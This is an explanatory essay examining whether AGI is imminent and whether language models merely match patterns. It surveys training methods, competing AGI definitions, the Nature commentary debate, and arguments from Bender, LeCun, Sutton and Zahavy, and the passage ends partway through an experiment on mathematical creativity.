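# The case that artificial general intelligence is not imminent and that language models only match patterns in human text

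## The two claims and what each one predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Large language models, which underlie products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that learn to predict text. Companies then train them further to follow instructions, solve problems and operate software. Researchers disagree about how close these models are to AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026).

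Sceptics tend to make two claims together. The first is that AGI is further off than AI companies and many forecasters say. The second is that language models only match and recombine patterns in text that people wrote. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other, and much of the evidence about how language models work has little bearing on how far off AGI is.

### How developers build a current system

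A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 to a few hundred thousand. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. Software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer takes a huge body of mostly human text, on the order of 10^13 tokens for a large model, and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, written θ, so as to make this quantity small:

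L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t = 1, …, T

Here x_t is the token that actually comes at position t, and p_θ is the probability the model gave it after seeing the tokens before it. A token that the model rated at 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it rated at 1% adds 4.6. The formula doesn't specify how a model should arrive at good predictions. A model can lower the loss by storing whole passages, and also by learning spelling rules, facts about geography or a way of adding numbers, wherever these help to predict the text. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser quotes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, holds that next-word prediction is a special task because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world. His view is consistent with the formula but can't be proved from it.

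After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it on examples of requests with good responses, often ones that people wrote or rated. They then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, an automatic check gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and training raises the probability of the token sequences that passed. This stage complicates the claim that language models only match patterns in human text, because it rewards whatever passes the check, even if nobody has written anything like it. But a model can only be rewarded for attempts that it already makes occasionally, so the search still starts from what the model learned in pretraining.

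Companies publish few details about how they train their models. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, was trained on public web data, licensed data and data from users and human trainers, and then trained with reinforcement learning to reason before responding. A model trained to reason writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Each step becomes input for the next, so a hard question can receive far more computation than an easy one. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools such as a browser, a code runner or a proof checker. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation at the time of answering and agent software as the four drivers of progress, and finds that all four were still working in October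 2026. A claim about what "language models" can do should therefore specify whether it means the pretrained network alone or the whole system, including reinforcement learning, reasoning steps and tools.

As of December 2026, the best of these systems do long professional tasks in ordinary software. According to Fried, OpenAI's examples for Astra include laying out a printed circuit board, building a three-dimensional city scene and drafting a tax return from a wage form. Astra also helped improve a result on gaps between prime numbers, and AI systems settled several well-known open problems in mathematics during the year. Their performance is still uneven. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra has a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92%, on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge.

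### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, set this definition beside the launch of Astra. The definition is attractive because it ties the term to something people care about. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) points out that it leaves open which occupations count, at what quality and cost, and under how much supervision. Economic value is also not a cognitive property, since a machine can displace a worker by being cheaper.

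*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by breadth, as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human intelligence built on a century of test results, and weights each at 10%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. A system that never forms lasting memories cannot score above 90%, however well it does everything else. AGI by this definition therefore cannot arrive until a system forms such memories, though a company might still find a way to hand most of its work to a system that lacks them.

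In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the software engineer who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, proposes another measure. He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" across a chosen range of tasks, after accounting for priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what the system starts with, including whatever its designers built in. Experience is the practice it gets, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from that practice. His formula is roughly generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience, averaged over tasks. He divides by priors and experience because a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a known task with enough data or hand-built knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have used general abilities to learn the game, but a chess program need not have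 any. Chollet does not present this as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on his proposal, accepts skill-acquisition efficiency as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it.

Judgements made in the same autumn about whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI differed with the definition used. Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", though he also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", a remark that Siegler (2026) quotes with some amusement in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, would call a system AGI if it could learn whatever people can learn, as efficiently as they do. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reports that Astra, in the more favourable of two set-ups, needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar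 games. It still declines to call Astra AGI because the games are closed-ended and follow fixed rules. Whether Astra met the economic definition remained open, because OpenAI reported no result for it on GDPval, a test built from paid professional tasks (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI was reached years ago, since even the early language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

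Nobody can say how soon artificial general intelligence will arrive until someone defines it, and small changes in wording can change the answer by decades. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing.

### The exchange in *Nature*

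In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning, argued that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, they reason that general intelligence cannot require perfection or mastery of everything, because no individual human has either, and that it cannot require a human kind of brain. People judge one another's intelligence by conversation and problem-solving, and they say machines should be held to the same standard. They sort the evidence into tiers, starting with adequate conversation. In one Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next tier is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The top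 tier is revolutionary discovery, which hardly any human achieves. They judged that the models of the time met every tier except the top one.

Their treatment of learning conflicts with Chollet's definition of intelligence. In a passage quoted by a reader of Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that a chess master who needed ten years to get there is as good a player as one who needed a single year. The example supports them if intelligence is the level someone reaches, but counts against them if, as Chollet holds, it is how little practice that person needed. Another reader of the philosophy blog, Daniel Story, points out that the commentary takes humans as the measure when it starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but then dismisses the objection about bodies as a bias in favour of humans.

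Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply with two arguments in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. The first is that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that benchmark scores are weak evidence of this because developers can train for the benchmark. This is a fair complaint about the threshold, and anyone can check it by trying the systems on messier work. The second is that different processes can produce similar outputs. Pigeons can learn to sort photographs by whether they contain people, and can do the same with new pictures, yet nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason flexibly. In an experiment on judging the reliability of news sources, language models often gave the same final ratings as human raters. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the humans lowered their confidence or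 withheld judgement, while the models still gave firm verdicts. This is a real difference between humans and 2025 models, but it is a difference in behaviour, found by looking beyond the final rating, so it is a reason to make behavioural tests more searching rather than give up on them.

Eryk Salvaggio finds fault with the whole method. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the commentary to functionalism, the view that anything that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. He argues that engineers optimise language models to produce text that looks like the product of thought, so testing them by whether their text looks that way is circular. This objection is strong against the Turing test and any exam whose marker responds to fluency. It is much weaker against tasks that can be checked without relying on anyone's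 impression. Salvaggio partly concedes this when he writes that code either runs or does not, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can.

### Why neither claim implies the other

Neither reply is a forecast. Even if Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that language models are sophisticated statistical approximators, concluding that AGI is not imminent requires two more premises. The first is that AGI, as defined, needs something such approximators lack. The second is that nobody will supply the missing part by the date in question. Someone who favours the economic definition may well reject the first premise, since an employer has no particular reason to ask how the work gets done.

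Chollet is the best-known person to have rejected the latter. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* summarises his argument that much of the models' apparent progress in their weak areas came from superficial, brittle fixes by human annotators, and that AGI would need deep learning combined with program synthesis, an automatic search for short programs that fit the evidence. He thus held a strong version of the claim about mechanism. Yet he had also cut his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five, and after Astra's results he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought the date forward again, according to a second-hand report in Pixel Magazine.

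Even if AGI is not imminent, it doesn't follow that language models only match patterns. A system could reason by fully general methods and still fall short of AGI because it lacked lasting memory, physical skill or affordable computing power. Gary Marcus is now close to this position, since he doubts that AGI has arrived but no longer describes the whole system as a matcher of surface patterns. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) accepted that Astra explicitly builds and manipulates symbolic models of the games it plays, an ability he had spent years saying AI needed. He called this vindicating but asked how robust the ability was, and he still denied that the results proved AGI. He expects Astra to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

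In a 2025 survey of 475 AI experts by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This view is compatible with any date for AGI, because the date would depend on how soon someone finds another approach. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon don't need a theory of how language models work, either. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. They base this on an estimate that one company's research is already moving at about twice its historical speed.

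The claim about dates is falsifiable if it takes the form "no system will meet definition D before year Y", preferably with a probability attached. It predicts that systems will keep failing some named part of D until then. The claim about mechanism predicts that a model's success on a problem depends on how closely the problem resembles its training data. How close the resemblance must be, and in what respect, depends on what "pattern-matching" means.

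### What "only pattern-matching" can mean

The phrase "only match patterns" is too broad. A schoolchild who adds two numbers column by column is also matching patterns, one pair of digits at a time. In everyday use, "stochastic parrot", the label Emily Bender and colleagues gave language models in 2021, is just as vague. Ranking the possible processes by how far each can take a model beyond its training text makes the claim testable. From least to most, they are recalling text verbatim, filling in templates, interpolating between similar cases, applying a collection of local rules, following a general procedure, and forming a new concept. The sum 36 + 59 can illustrate all of these except the last.

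If a model adds by verbatim recall, it reproduces a string such as "36 + 59 = 95" that occurred in its training data. A model could store the sums of all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. But there are about 8 × 10^19 ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, millions of times more than there are tokens in the training data. Accuracy should therefore be near perfect on short sums and collapse on long ones. Among sums of equal length, the model should get exactly those in its training data right.

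A model that fills in templates can handle some changes in wording. It has stored the sum together with frames such as "Anna has _ apples and buys _ more", and it puts the numbers into the frame. It still answers correctly when the names or the fruit change. It fails when it hasn't stored the sum, or when the story's structure differs from the frame, for instance when Anna gives the apples away.

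A model that interpolates estimates an answer from similar examples it has stored. If it has stored 35 + 60 = 95 and 36 + 60 = 96, it can place 36 + 59 in the mid-nineties but can't determine the exact answer. Its wrong answers should therefore be close ones, such as 94 or 96, far more often than distant ones, such as 40. Final digits should be less reliable than leading ones, and errors should grow as the numbers move away from the range the stored examples cover well.

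A collection of local rules can give exactly the right answer to sums absent from the model's training data. For 36 + 59, one rule might be that a number just over 35 plus a number just under 60 is somewhere in the nineties, and another that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Only 95 satisfies both. If a model adds this way, its errors should cluster where no rule applies or two rules conflict. They are likely in sums such as 45,678 + 54,329 = 100,007, where a carry from the last column changes every digit to its left.

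A general procedure adds 36 and 59 column by column. Six and nine make 15, which gives a 5 and a carried 1; three, five and the carried 1 make 9, so the answer is 95. The same steps work for numbers of any length, familiar or not, and the only errors are slips in carrying them out. If each column comes out right 99.9% of the time, a fifty-digit sum comes out right about 95% of the time. Accuracy therefore falls gradually as the numbers get longer, whereas with verbatim recall it would drop abruptly. The procedure also works in other bases once the carrying rule is adjusted. In base twelve, 36 + 59 is 93, and a system that carries at twelve instead of ten will get that answer, while one that relies on stored decimal sums will still answer 95.

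This sum cannot test whether a model can form a new concept, because textbooks already teach the carrying method. A fair test would be to train a model on text that contains no place-value notation and see whether it invents such a notation itself.

A model that correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59 could be recalling the sum verbatim, following the general procedure for addition, or doing something in between. An experimenter can tell these apart by choosing many sums for the purpose and looking at which ones the model gets right and wrong. A model may also use different methods for different sums. It may recall 2 + 2, apply local rules to 36 + 59, and carry out the full procedure for longer numbers when it can write the columns down. If an agent calls a calculator, the general procedure it uses is in the calculator, so its answers are evidence about the whole system rather than the network.

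The scale differs slightly from Chollet's. He distinguishes no generalisation, local generalisation (new examples of a known task), broad generalisation (unforeseen situations within a wide domain) and extreme generalisation (wholly new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones). On his account, a sorting program proved correct does not generalise at all, because the proof already covers every list. By the same reasoning, a model that executes the carrying method perfectly shows little intelligence by doing so. Its intelligence would show in how it learned the method and from how many examples.

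### Block's look-up table and a count of sentences

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block published a thought experiment about a machine that converses entirely by verbatim recall. Programmers write down every sensible conversation of a given length, such as an hour of typing, and store them all in the machine. When the user types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly the exchange so far and prints the next line from it. The machine would pass any Turing test of that length, yet it only looks things up. Block concluded that whatever intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers, and so intelligence cannot consist in behaviour alone.

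Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, pressed this objection against the *Nature* commentary in the discussion at Daily Nous. The standard reply is that the table would be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin accepts this but considers it irrelevant, and he is right as far as the concept of intelligence goes, since the example only has to be possible in principle. Size still matters a great deal for the empirical question of what actual models do. Maudlin then adds that language models prove an unintelligent system with generally good outputs need not be so big, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

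People put questions to language models in words that nobody has used before, and the models return whole pages that fit the question. Verbatim recall cannot fully explain this, because a training set contains too few of the possible sequences of text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible sequences of 20 tokens, and a training set of 10^13 tokens contains at most about 10^13 of them. Nearly all the possible sequences are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens on average could sensibly come next at each position, there would be 10^20 sensible sequences, ten million times more than the training set can hold. For the training set to hold them all, the average number of sensible choices would have to fall to about 4.5. For passages of 200 tokens it would have to fall to about 1.2, which would leave a writer almost no choice of words. Recall is still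 a good explanation when a model produces a famous quotation or answers a standard exam question or 36 + 59.

The count doesn't help decide among the other rungs, because sentences nobody has written before are easy to produce. One template with five slots and a thousand possible fillers for each yields 10^15 different sentences, a hundred times the number of tokens in the training set, and a program of a few lines could print them all.

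## Arguments that text alone cannot teach general intelligence

Language models do more than recall text verbatim, but text might still lack something that general intelligence requires. Researchers have suggested that the missing element is meaning, sensory data, goals, or the ability to invent new axioms. They argue mostly from principle, so their conclusions depend on premises about what text contains and how developers train models. Some of those premises are less true now than they were in 2020.

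### The octopus and the stochastic parrot

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at noticing which signals tend to follow which. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It manages small talk well. When she describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts, vague praise is a good enough reply. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

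Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between linguistic forms, such as written words, and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets, because its training data contain only forms and nobody can learn a relation by observing only one side of it. By the same reasoning, they argue, a model that sees only Java source code, and never a program's inputs and outputs, should be unable to work out what the program does when it runs.

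Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the idea its famous name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Most of the paper deals with the costs of ever-larger models and the biases in their training data. But it also describes a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. On this view, readers supply the meaning themselves because they treat fluent text as the product of someone's intentions.

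In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) still describe chatbots as programs that predict words from other words, but they mainly criticize the term AGI, which they consider vague and useful to executives who want public money without accountability. They cite a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. This is a fair criticism of how companies use the term, but it is irrelevant to what a model can learn. Their description of chatbots also fits pretraining but not the reinforcement learning that follows it.

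People can learn a relation while seeing only one side of it, if the other side helped to cause what they see. The premise that they can't is the weakest in the argument. Suppose merchants' letters give the straight-line distances between three towns as 30, 40 and 50 kilometres. Since 30² + 40² = 50², a reader can work out that the towns form a right-angled triangle. No letter needs to mention an angle, because the positions of the towns determined the distances that people wrote down. But the reader won't learn from the letters which way is north, or how to recognise any of the towns on arrival. Text can therefore convey much of the world's structure without showing how that structure corresponds to actual things. This limitation matters more for a robot than for a system that writes proofs.

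Reconstructing the triangle also improves a model's prediction of the next letter, so pretraining somewhat encourages it. The computer scientist François Fleuret takes a middle position in *LLMs learn the shadow of the world through language* (2026). He accepts that models absorb an implicit world model from text but calls it a shadow of language, which is itself a shadow of the world model that people build from their senses. Testing whether real models contain such structure requires experiments on their internal workings. *Against LLM reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites some evidence from very simple cases, in which small networks learned fully general algorithms for binary and modular addition from examples made only of symbols.

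Bender and Koller also put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got useless replies. Current models give sensible advice, which shows that enough text can make up for what the octopus lacked, at least in emergencies that people have written about. This doesn't refute the thought experiment, because the models' training text contains plenty about bears and improvised weapons, whereas the octopus had heard nothing about either. The Java example is more outdated. Reinforcement learning now rewards models for programs that run correctly, so for code the training data no longer consist of form alone.

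### LeCun's comparison with a four-year-old

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, agrees with Bender that fluency misleads people. Systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart", he told an audience in April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). His explanation is that they get too little data of the right kind. In his slides for that lecture, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, compares the training text of a large model with what a child has seen by the age of four:

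Text: 3 × 10^13 tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10^14 bytes

Vision: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^6 bytes = 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

The figure of 2 megabytes per second comes from 2 million optic nerve fibres that each carry about one byte per second. Reading the text would take a person 400,000 years at nine hours a day, yet the child has taken in slightly more data. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (IT之家, 30 November 2026) covers an interview in which LeCun repeated the comparison with a range of 20 to 30 trillion tokens. At 20 trillion, the child has taken in nearly twice as much data. He concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

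The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if bytes measure how much there is to learn. By that measure, a child who looks at the ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 2.4 billion tokens of text, or about 16,000 long books. Text is far denser because people have already selected and organised what they write down. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that humanity took tens of thousands of years to get from retinal images to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. A textbook gives a model the same equations in a few lines. Russell meant his remark as a criticism, since he has seen no deep learning system form concepts through a comparable process. A model that has read the equations in a book has not shown that it could have discovered them.

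People blind from birth receive none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, and they learn to speak and reason as well as anyone else. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox as a baby, held Isaac Newton's former chair of mathematics at Cambridge and lectured on optics. These examples show that a four-year-old's intelligence doesn't depend on 10^14 bytes of visual data. They don't show that a mind can develop without any senses, because blind children still hear, touch and move around.

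Developers now train the leading models on images and, in some cases, video as well as text. LeCun's slides suggest that visual data are not scarce. He equates the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has seen with about half an hour of uploads to YouTube. V-JEPA 2, a video model that he helped to develop at Meta, learned from a million hours, over 60 times as much as the child. LeCun's argument is really about how a system learns from what it sees, because if the quantity of data were the obstacle, V-JEPA 2 should already have overtaken the four-year-old.

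In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that the method behind language models fails for video. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary because the vocabulary is fairly small. Nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, or about 10^24,082. A model that instead predicts the average of the likely futures produces a blurry image. Some researchers cut frames into small squares and treat each one like a word, but LeCun thinks this doesn't work very well.

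He proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which makes its predictions about a summary of the scene rather than about pixels. One network, the encoder, turns each frame x into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, takes those numbers and an action a, and estimates the numbers for the next frame. Training makes this error small:

‖Pred(Enc(x_t), a_t) − Enc(x_{t+1})‖²

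The encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. It could also reduce the error to zero by giving the same numbers for every frame, so developers add a condition that forces it to keep information. LeCun calls the result a world model. An agent with such a model can plan by predicting the outcomes of many possible sequences of actions and choosing the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to its goal.

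*DMES*, a preprint that compares V-JEPA 2 with language models at predicting physical events, provides some support for this approach. V-JEPA 2 has 300 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while the largest language model has 355 billion. V-JEPA 2's mean score was 0.692 and the language models' means ranged from 0.320 to 0.600, but its lead over the best of them was not statistically significant. The language models also wrote near-perfect physics code in some conditions, so an agent that can run a simulation may do better than a model that has to predict the outcome directly.

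LeCun's favourite examples are everyday physical skills. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, and a ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher without any training, yet no company sells a domestic robot that can do these chores or a car that can drive itself anywhere. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him saying in July 2026 that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video and industrial sensor data. His examples are good evidence that AI has not reached human-level physical skill. But the 17-year-old has already spent 17 years learning how objects move and how people behave, and Chollet's measure counts that experience too. LeCun would agree, since he thinks a world model acquired beforehand makes quick learning possible. He also has a commercial interest in the question, because he left Meta to found AMI, a company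 that builds world models, with about $1 billion in initial funding, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

LeCun's concession about symbols matters more for forecasts. He writes in his slides that predicting the next item works "great for text and other discrete symbol sequences", and he accepts that AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad. He also told Manyika that a computer can run programs and check proofs, so a system can rate its own attempts at them, while most other answers need a human judge. If he is right, a system could meet much of OpenAI's economic definition of AGI without being able to load a dishwasher. LeCun thinks the term AGI makes no sense, because human intelligence is specialised. He has no doubt, though, that machines will eventually surpass people. His separate argument that small errors accumulate over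 a long answer is mathematical and doesn't depend on the comparison with a child.

### Sutton on imitation and experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, thinks language models are probably a dead end and that AI should learn from its own experience. No amount of video would be enough, in his view, if the system only watched it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he used the AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. He argues that a model trained this way learns what a person would say in a given situation, while an animal learns what will happen if it acts. Since the model never finds out what its actions led to, its only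 standard of success is resemblance to human text, and nothing corrects it when that text is wrong.

This is an accurate description of pretraining, but it doesn't fit the later training. The difference is visible in the mathematics. For a sequence of tokens y, write ∇ log p_θ(y) for the change to the model's internal numbers θ that most quickly makes y more likely. The two stages then change θ in these directions:

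Pretraining: the average of ∇ log p_θ(y) over sequences y that people wrote

Reinforcement learning: the average of R(y) ∇ log p_θ(y) over sequences y that the model produced itself

Here R(y) is the reward of 1 or 0 from the automatic check. The second formula contains no human text, and the check defines success independently of anyone's opinion. For problems that have such a check, the system has a goal in Sutton's sense and learns from the consequences of its actions.

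Reinforcement learning still depends on imitation to get started. If one attempt in a thousand passes, a thousand attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success to reinforce. If the model instead picked 200 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance of any particular answer would be about 1 in 10^940. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy replied to Sutton that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can soon run because evolution has already provided most of that ability. Karpathy regards pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution.

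Sutton's criticism remains strong where results can't be checked automatically and where a system should keep learning while it works. Developers choose the tasks and rewards in advance, and a released model's weights normally stay fixed during use. Sceptics disagree on the remedy. LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in most cases and build systems that plan with a world model.

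### Zahavy's argument about new axioms

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models only work out the consequences of ideas that people gave them. A system could have this limitation even if it had goals and plenty of experience. Tom Zahavy works at Google DeepMind, where he contributed to the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, so he does not dismiss what AI can do.

Zahavy relies on a distinction that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans. Deduction is applying a rule to a case. If all the beans in the bag are white and these beans are from the bag, then these beans are white. Induction is inferring the rule from cases. If every bean drawn from the bag so far has been white, then all the beans in it are probably white. Abduction is guessing an explanation. If all the beans in the bag are white and there are white beans on the table, then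 perhaps they came from the bag. Zahavy also counts guessing a new rule to explain something surprising as abduction. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction.

Zahavy's example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He argues that induction could not have led to it, because Newton's theory made almost no errors that a better theory could reduce. Experiments had shown that an object's resistance to acceleration and its response to gravity are equal to within about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Deduction could not have supplied the theory's axioms either, since deduction starts from axioms. Einstein instead imagined someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and a physicist in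 a box accelerating through space, who would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. He inferred that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Zahavy regards these thought experiments as simulations of bodily experience, and argues that a language model cannot run them because it has never had such experience.

Zahavy concedes that a modern model, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. It might even avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann nearly had the right equations but wrongly believed that the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Zahavy also accepts that a model could search the scientific literature and notice that Newtonian physics contradicts the theory of electromagnetism. This second concession undermines his claim that there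 was no error to learn from, because a contradiction between two successful theories is also an error, even if every measurement agrees with one or the other.

Zahavy proposes supplying the missing experience with interactive simulators such as DeepMind's Genie, in which a system can act and see what happens. He limits this proposal to the physical sciences and thinks a jump in mathematics would need a different kind of simulation. The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 therefore don't refute his argument about physics.

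Several replies question the need for a body. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises an August 2026 blog post in which the researcher Yong Zheng-Xin pointed out that there is more than one route to general relativity. Richard Feynman later reached the same equations by treating gravity as the effect of a massless particle, in a largely deductive argument from special relativity and quantum field theory. But Feynman already knew the result he was trying to derive, and quantum field theory did not exist in 1915. A fairer test would give a model only what physicists knew at the time, as some experiments with models trained on old text try to do.

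In *Abduction Without a Body* (2026), Michael Farmer grants that bodily experience is one route to new hypotheses but denies that it is the only one. He focuses on what he calls identity abduction, the conjecture that two structures from different fields are really the same thing. To count, a conjecture must state exactly what corresponds to what, have a consequence that others can verify, come before the verification, and not be supplied in the prompt. In the one case he describes, a model that could read images looked at a diagram from a theory about lasting traces of gravitational waves. It proposed that the theory's central structure was equivalent to one that cosmologists use to map mass from the distorted images of galaxies, and then verified this. One good example is enough to refute the claim that no system without a body can do this, and Farmer claims no more for it. However, his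 conditions don't rule out that the correspondence, or something close to it, was in the model's training data.

Balani and Panda themselves prefer the example of Max Planck, who introduced the quantum in 1900. In classical physics every mode of vibration of the electromagnetic field inside a hot object has the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. There are more and more modes at higher frequencies, so the total energy comes out infinite. Planck assumed that energy at frequency ν comes only in units of hν, where h is a new constant. The average energy of a mode then becomes

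hν / (e^{hν/kT} − 1)

This is close to kT at low frequencies, where the classical formula worked, but only about 0.0005 kT where hν is ten times kT, and the total is finite. Planck derived this mathematically, without imagining any bodily sensation. Balani and Panda exaggerate how little data he had, since he was responding mainly to new infrared measurements. The physicist Paul Ehrenfest coined the phrase "ultraviolet catastrophe" for the infinite total only in 1911. Even so, the example counts against the need for a body.

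They don't conclude that language models can jump. They think that a system will only give up a failing rule if its errors carry a physical penalty, and that a language model uses the same energy whether it is right or wrong. Their main theoretical support is a proof that a model's uncertainty about the next token depends only on its internal numbers, a sampling setting and the text it has been given. They infer that its uncertainty cannot reflect whether a problem is unfamiliar, but this doesn't follow, because the problem is part of the text. They also cite an experiment in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered every question about established results but only 17% of those that required extrapolation, with almost no change in its uncertainty. This shows that the model's uncertainty is a poor indicator of its errors, but not that a physical penalty would fix the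 problem.

Another objection is that there may be no single jump to make. In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) describes several ways mathematicians have created concepts. Alan Turing turned the work of a clerk following written rules into a mathematical object. Évariste Galois developed the idea of a group to explain why some equations have no solution of the usual kind. Gangloff suspects current AI is good at finding objects of a type the problem already names but poor at inventing new types, though he treats this as an open empirical question.

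Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato made part of the dispute measurable in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (August 2026). They divide a jump into four steps: having a default way to complete partial data, replacing it when it breaks the rules, agreeing with later observations, and building further jumps on top. Their experiment tests whether models can replace the default. In the simplest puzzle, a hidden set lies between two known sets of one element each. An operation on the hidden set must keep in place the element that comes from the first known set, and applying the operation twice must return every element to where it started. The default answer is a hidden set with one element, on which the operation does nothing. The experimenters then add that the operation must change something and that the set has at most three elements. The operation now has to swap two elements other than the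 one that stays in place, so the set must have exactly three.

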